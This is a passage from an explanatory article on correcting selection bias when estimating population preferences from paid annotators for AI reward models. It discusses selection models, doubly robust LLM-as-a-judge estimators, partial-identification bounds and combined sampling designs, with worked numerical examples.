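Selection models such as Heckman's are meant to relax that assumption. *Correcting for non-response bias in contingent valuation surveys concerning environmental non-market goods* (2016) applied one to an online-panel survey of how much people would pay for a cleaner river. Some of the variables that affected whether panel members took part also affected how much they would pay. The study adjusted the estimated value with a model that included a correlation between participation and willingness to pay. If people who are unexpectedly keen to take part are also unexpectedly keen on clean water, such a model lowers the estimate for everyone else.

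To fit such a model, a developer would need data on people who saw the annotation job and didn't apply. Varying the pay at random could provide useful evidence. Suppose the developer splits a list of people randomly in half and offers each half a different rate. At the lower rate, 2% accept, and 67% of them are type B. At the higher rate, 6% accept, and 55% of them are type B. If everyone who accepts the lower rate would also accept the higher one, the extra 4% must be about 49% type B. People who are harder to recruit therefore seem less fond of long answers. The selection model extends this pattern to the 94% who refused even the higher rate, so its estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of a curve.

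*Graph-Preference Learning* (ICML 2026) addresses selection through networks. People who have more connections or are more active on the platform that collects feedback are easier to reach, so their preferences can dominate a reward model. The method uses relationships between the people who give feedback to reweight their judgements to match a chosen target population. In experiments on simulated networks and language-model preference data, it recovered the target population's preferences more accurately than standard methods and reduced performance differences between language groups.

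Weighting by network connections could help if annotators recruit their friends, since a person with ten friends in the pool has more chances to be recruited than a person with one. The correction depends on those connections explaining who takes part. If people of one type are keener on the job than equally well-connected people of another type, network data alone won't show the difference.

### Combining predictions, weights and AI personas

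An analyst can also predict the judgements of people outside the pool. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, use AI personas to improve the predictions. A persona is a language model with instructions to rate an answer as a person with certain characteristics would. Their estimator treats the persona's rating as one more clue to the human rating, and then checks the predictions against the ratings that real people gave:

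estimate = average over the target of μ̂ + average over the pool of α̂ × (Y − μ̂)

Here Y is a person's actual rating, μ̂ is the predicted rating, and α̂ is a weight that corrects for the difference between the pool and the target population. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because either good predictions or good weights can be enough for an accurate estimate.

The education example shows why. Let Y be 1 for type B and 0 for type A, and suppose a poor prediction model gives everyone a 50% chance of being type B. Its average over the target population is 50%. In the pool, where selection depends only on education, the prediction is 10 points too low for graduates and 30 points too high for others. With the correct weights, the average correction is

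0.8 × 0.625 × 10 − 0.2 × 2.5 × 30 = −10 points

which brings the estimate to 40%. If the model instead correctly predicts 60% for graduates and 20% for others, the errors average out to zero within each group, and even the wrong weights do no harm.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on one fully synthetic dataset and on two based on real conversations. One used PRISM and the other used DICES, a collection of human safety ratings. They made the pool's conversations and demographics differ from the target's, and made some raters drop out. They then counted how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average rating:

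| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, an earlier way of combining human and AI ratings | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Best doubly robust version | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The method clearly improved on the alternatives, though on DICES its intervals missed the true value more often than they should have. The DICES ratings came from people, but the PRISM test provides little evidence about people because GPT-5 generated its "human" ratings. The personas didn't have to be very accurate. On DICES, GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of only 0.43 with human ratings and still improved on those from weaker models.

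The method assumes "no concept drift", meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics give the same distribution of ratings to a given answer in the pool and in the target population. Selection on taste breaks this assumption. When type B people are three times as likely to be selected, a prediction model trained on the pool would predict 82% for graduates and 43% for others, and the estimator would again give 62%. Guerdan and colleagues leave the effect of breaking this assumption to future work.

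*Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the logit models used in choice studies. In a study of vaccine choices, a language model predicted people's choices with only 54% accuracy, but using its output as extra information halved the estimation error and cut the number of human answers needed by more than 75%. The paper's extension to unrepresentative samples assumes that choices depend on recorded characteristics in the same way in the sample and the target population. It estimates one set of weights for the whole target market, so it would not directly show how many people are like Anna and how many are like Ben.

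### Bounds instead of a corrected figure

A developer who doubts these assumptions can calculate the range of population shares consistent with the pool. Aronow and Lee (2013), in *Interval estimation of population means under unknown but bounded probabilities*, show how to do this when the analyst can set limits on people's chances of selection. They applied the method to a sample of needles from a syringe tracking and testing programme in New Haven.

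Suppose a pool contains two types of people, A and B, and type B makes up 67% of it, which is odds of 2 to 1. The developer believes that neither type was more than three times as likely as the other to become an annotator. If type B was three times as likely, the odds in the population are 2/3 to 1, a share of 40%. If type A was three times as likely, the odds are 6 to 1, a share of 86%. Type B's share of the population is therefore between 40% and 86%, leaving aside sampling error.

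This range is too wide to establish that most people lean towards thorough answers. That conclusion would be false if type B were more than twice as likely to be selected. If type B made up 90% of the pool, the same limit of three would give a range from 75% to 96%, and the developer could be fairly confident that most people do lean towards thorough answers. Bounds can therefore support some decisions even when no single estimate is trustworthy.

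The limit is hard to choose. A limit of two instead of three would give a range of 50% to 80%, which excludes the true 40% from the earlier example. The data can't show which limit is right, though a pay experiment like the one above could suggest a plausible one.

Weighting first can make the range more informative. In the education example with selection on taste, the pool's shares are 82% for graduates and 43% for others. Applying a limit of three within each group and then averaging gives a range of 40% to 81%, which just includes the true share. Applying the limit to the raw 74% gives 49% to 90%, which excludes the true share because education has made the overall imbalance between the types greater than threefold.

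*Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) limits a different quantity: the gap between the average of the people in the sample and the average of everyone else. In its example, the true average of a population of six is 0.417, but the three people the researcher sees average 0.1. The other three must average about 0.73, so the resulting range includes the true average only if the limit is about 0.63 or more. When a pool is a tiny part of the population, this limit is almost the same as a limit on the error in the pool's average. With such a pool, a developer who found a share of 67% and allowed a gap of up to 20 points would get a range of 47% to 87%.

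Assumptions about the shape of the distribution can narrow the range further. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (2017) does this by assuming, for example, that the distribution of the population's values is symmetric or log-concave. A log-concave distribution has a single peak, which may be reasonable for some tastes. But if people divide into a group like Anna and a group like Ben, the real distribution could have two peaks, and the narrower range could be wrong.

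### Tastes from the pool, shares from a probability sample

New data from the target population can replace a guess about selection, but adding a few randomly chosen people to the pool does little. If a pool of 10,000 annotators is 67% type B and the developer adds 400 people from a population that is 40% type B, the combined share is still 66%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem with AI labelers, where mixing a few human comparisons into a large set of AI comparisons does not generally correct the AI's bias.

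A better design uses each source for what it can estimate well. The developer first fits a latent class model to the large pool and learns the taste vectors of types A and B. It then draws a small probability sample from the target population, shows each person a few comparisons, and estimates only the share of each type. If s is the share of type B, the developer keeps β_A and β_B fixed and chooses the s that maximises

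log L(s) = Σₙ wₙ ln [ s ∏ₜ Lₙₜ(β_B) + (1 − s) ∏ₜ Lₙₜ(β_A) ]

where n now runs over the people in the probability sample and wₙ corrects for their unequal chances of selection. The pool's own type shares don't enter the formula, so it doesn't matter whether type B was 67% of the annotators or 95%.

One comparison per person is enough in principle to estimate the share of type B people. Type B people pick the thorough answer 73% of the time and type A people 27%. If 45% of the sample picks the thorough answer, the share of type B is (45 − 27) / (73 − 27), or about 40%. With 400 people and equal weights, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. With ten comparisons each, it would fall to about 5 points, almost as small as if everyone's type were known exactly.

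That means 4,000 comparisons, far fewer than the roughly 162,000 in Anthropic's early data. The sample can be small because it is used to estimate only one number, while the weights on the features, which may be many, come from the pool. A developer could do the same with a mixture of reward models by training one for each type on the pool and estimating each type's share from the sample.

A probability sample can help even if its members don't compare any answers. An existing survey might record people's education, religion and use of chatbots. The analyst combines its respondents with the annotators, uses these characteristics to predict which group each person belongs to, and gives more weight to annotators who resemble the survey's respondents. This approach still depends on exchangeability, as the title of Li's *Exchangeability assumption in propensity-score based adjustment methods*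 indicates. A developer who wants to correct for selection on taste needs a sample whose members compare answers.

### When the combined design fails

The combined design works only if annotators of each type have the same tastes as people of that type in the population. This is less likely when tastes vary smoothly.

A type may also be missing from the pool. Suppose 30% of the population are type C, who want one-line answers and pick the brief answer 95% of the time. The rest are 60% type A and 40% type B, so type B makes up 28% of the population. If the pool contains no type C people, the model treats everyone as type A or type B. With one comparison per person, it would estimate type B's share at about 14%, half the true figure, because type C's brief picks cancel out many of type B's thorough ones.

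Several comparisons per person would expose this problem. If everyone were type A or B, at most about 4% of people would pick the brief answer in ten out of ten comparisons, but in this population about 20% would. The developer could then add a third type and estimate its tastes from the probability sample, though less precisely than from a large pool.

Paid annotators may also answer differently from the public. Suppose the client's guideline favours completeness, so type A annotators pick the thorough answer 50% of the time instead of 27%, and type B annotators pick it 85% of the time. The public, who have no guideline, pick it 45% of the time. Because 45% is below even type A's 50%, the model would estimate that nobody in the population is type B.

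Careless answers cause a smaller error in this example. If 30% of annotators' clicks were random, type A would appear to pick the thorough answer 34% of the time and type B 66%, and the estimated share of type B would be 36% instead of 40%. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that methods for combining opt-in and probability samples generally assume that answers are accurate, although research has found considerable measurement error in commercial opt-in surveys. A developer could check for both problems by asking some annotators to judge a set of pairs by their own preferences instead of the guideline, and to judge some of those pairs again on another day.

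Finally, people can refuse an invitation. If type B people were three times as likely as type A people to accept an invitation to compare chatbot answers, the small sample would also be 67% type B. Inviting people to a general survey, without mentioning chatbots, would make such a difference less likely. The developer can also apply bounds to the small sample. If the sample is 40% type B and neither type was more than one and a half times as likely to respond as the other, type B's share of the population is between 31% and 50%, before allowing for sampling error.
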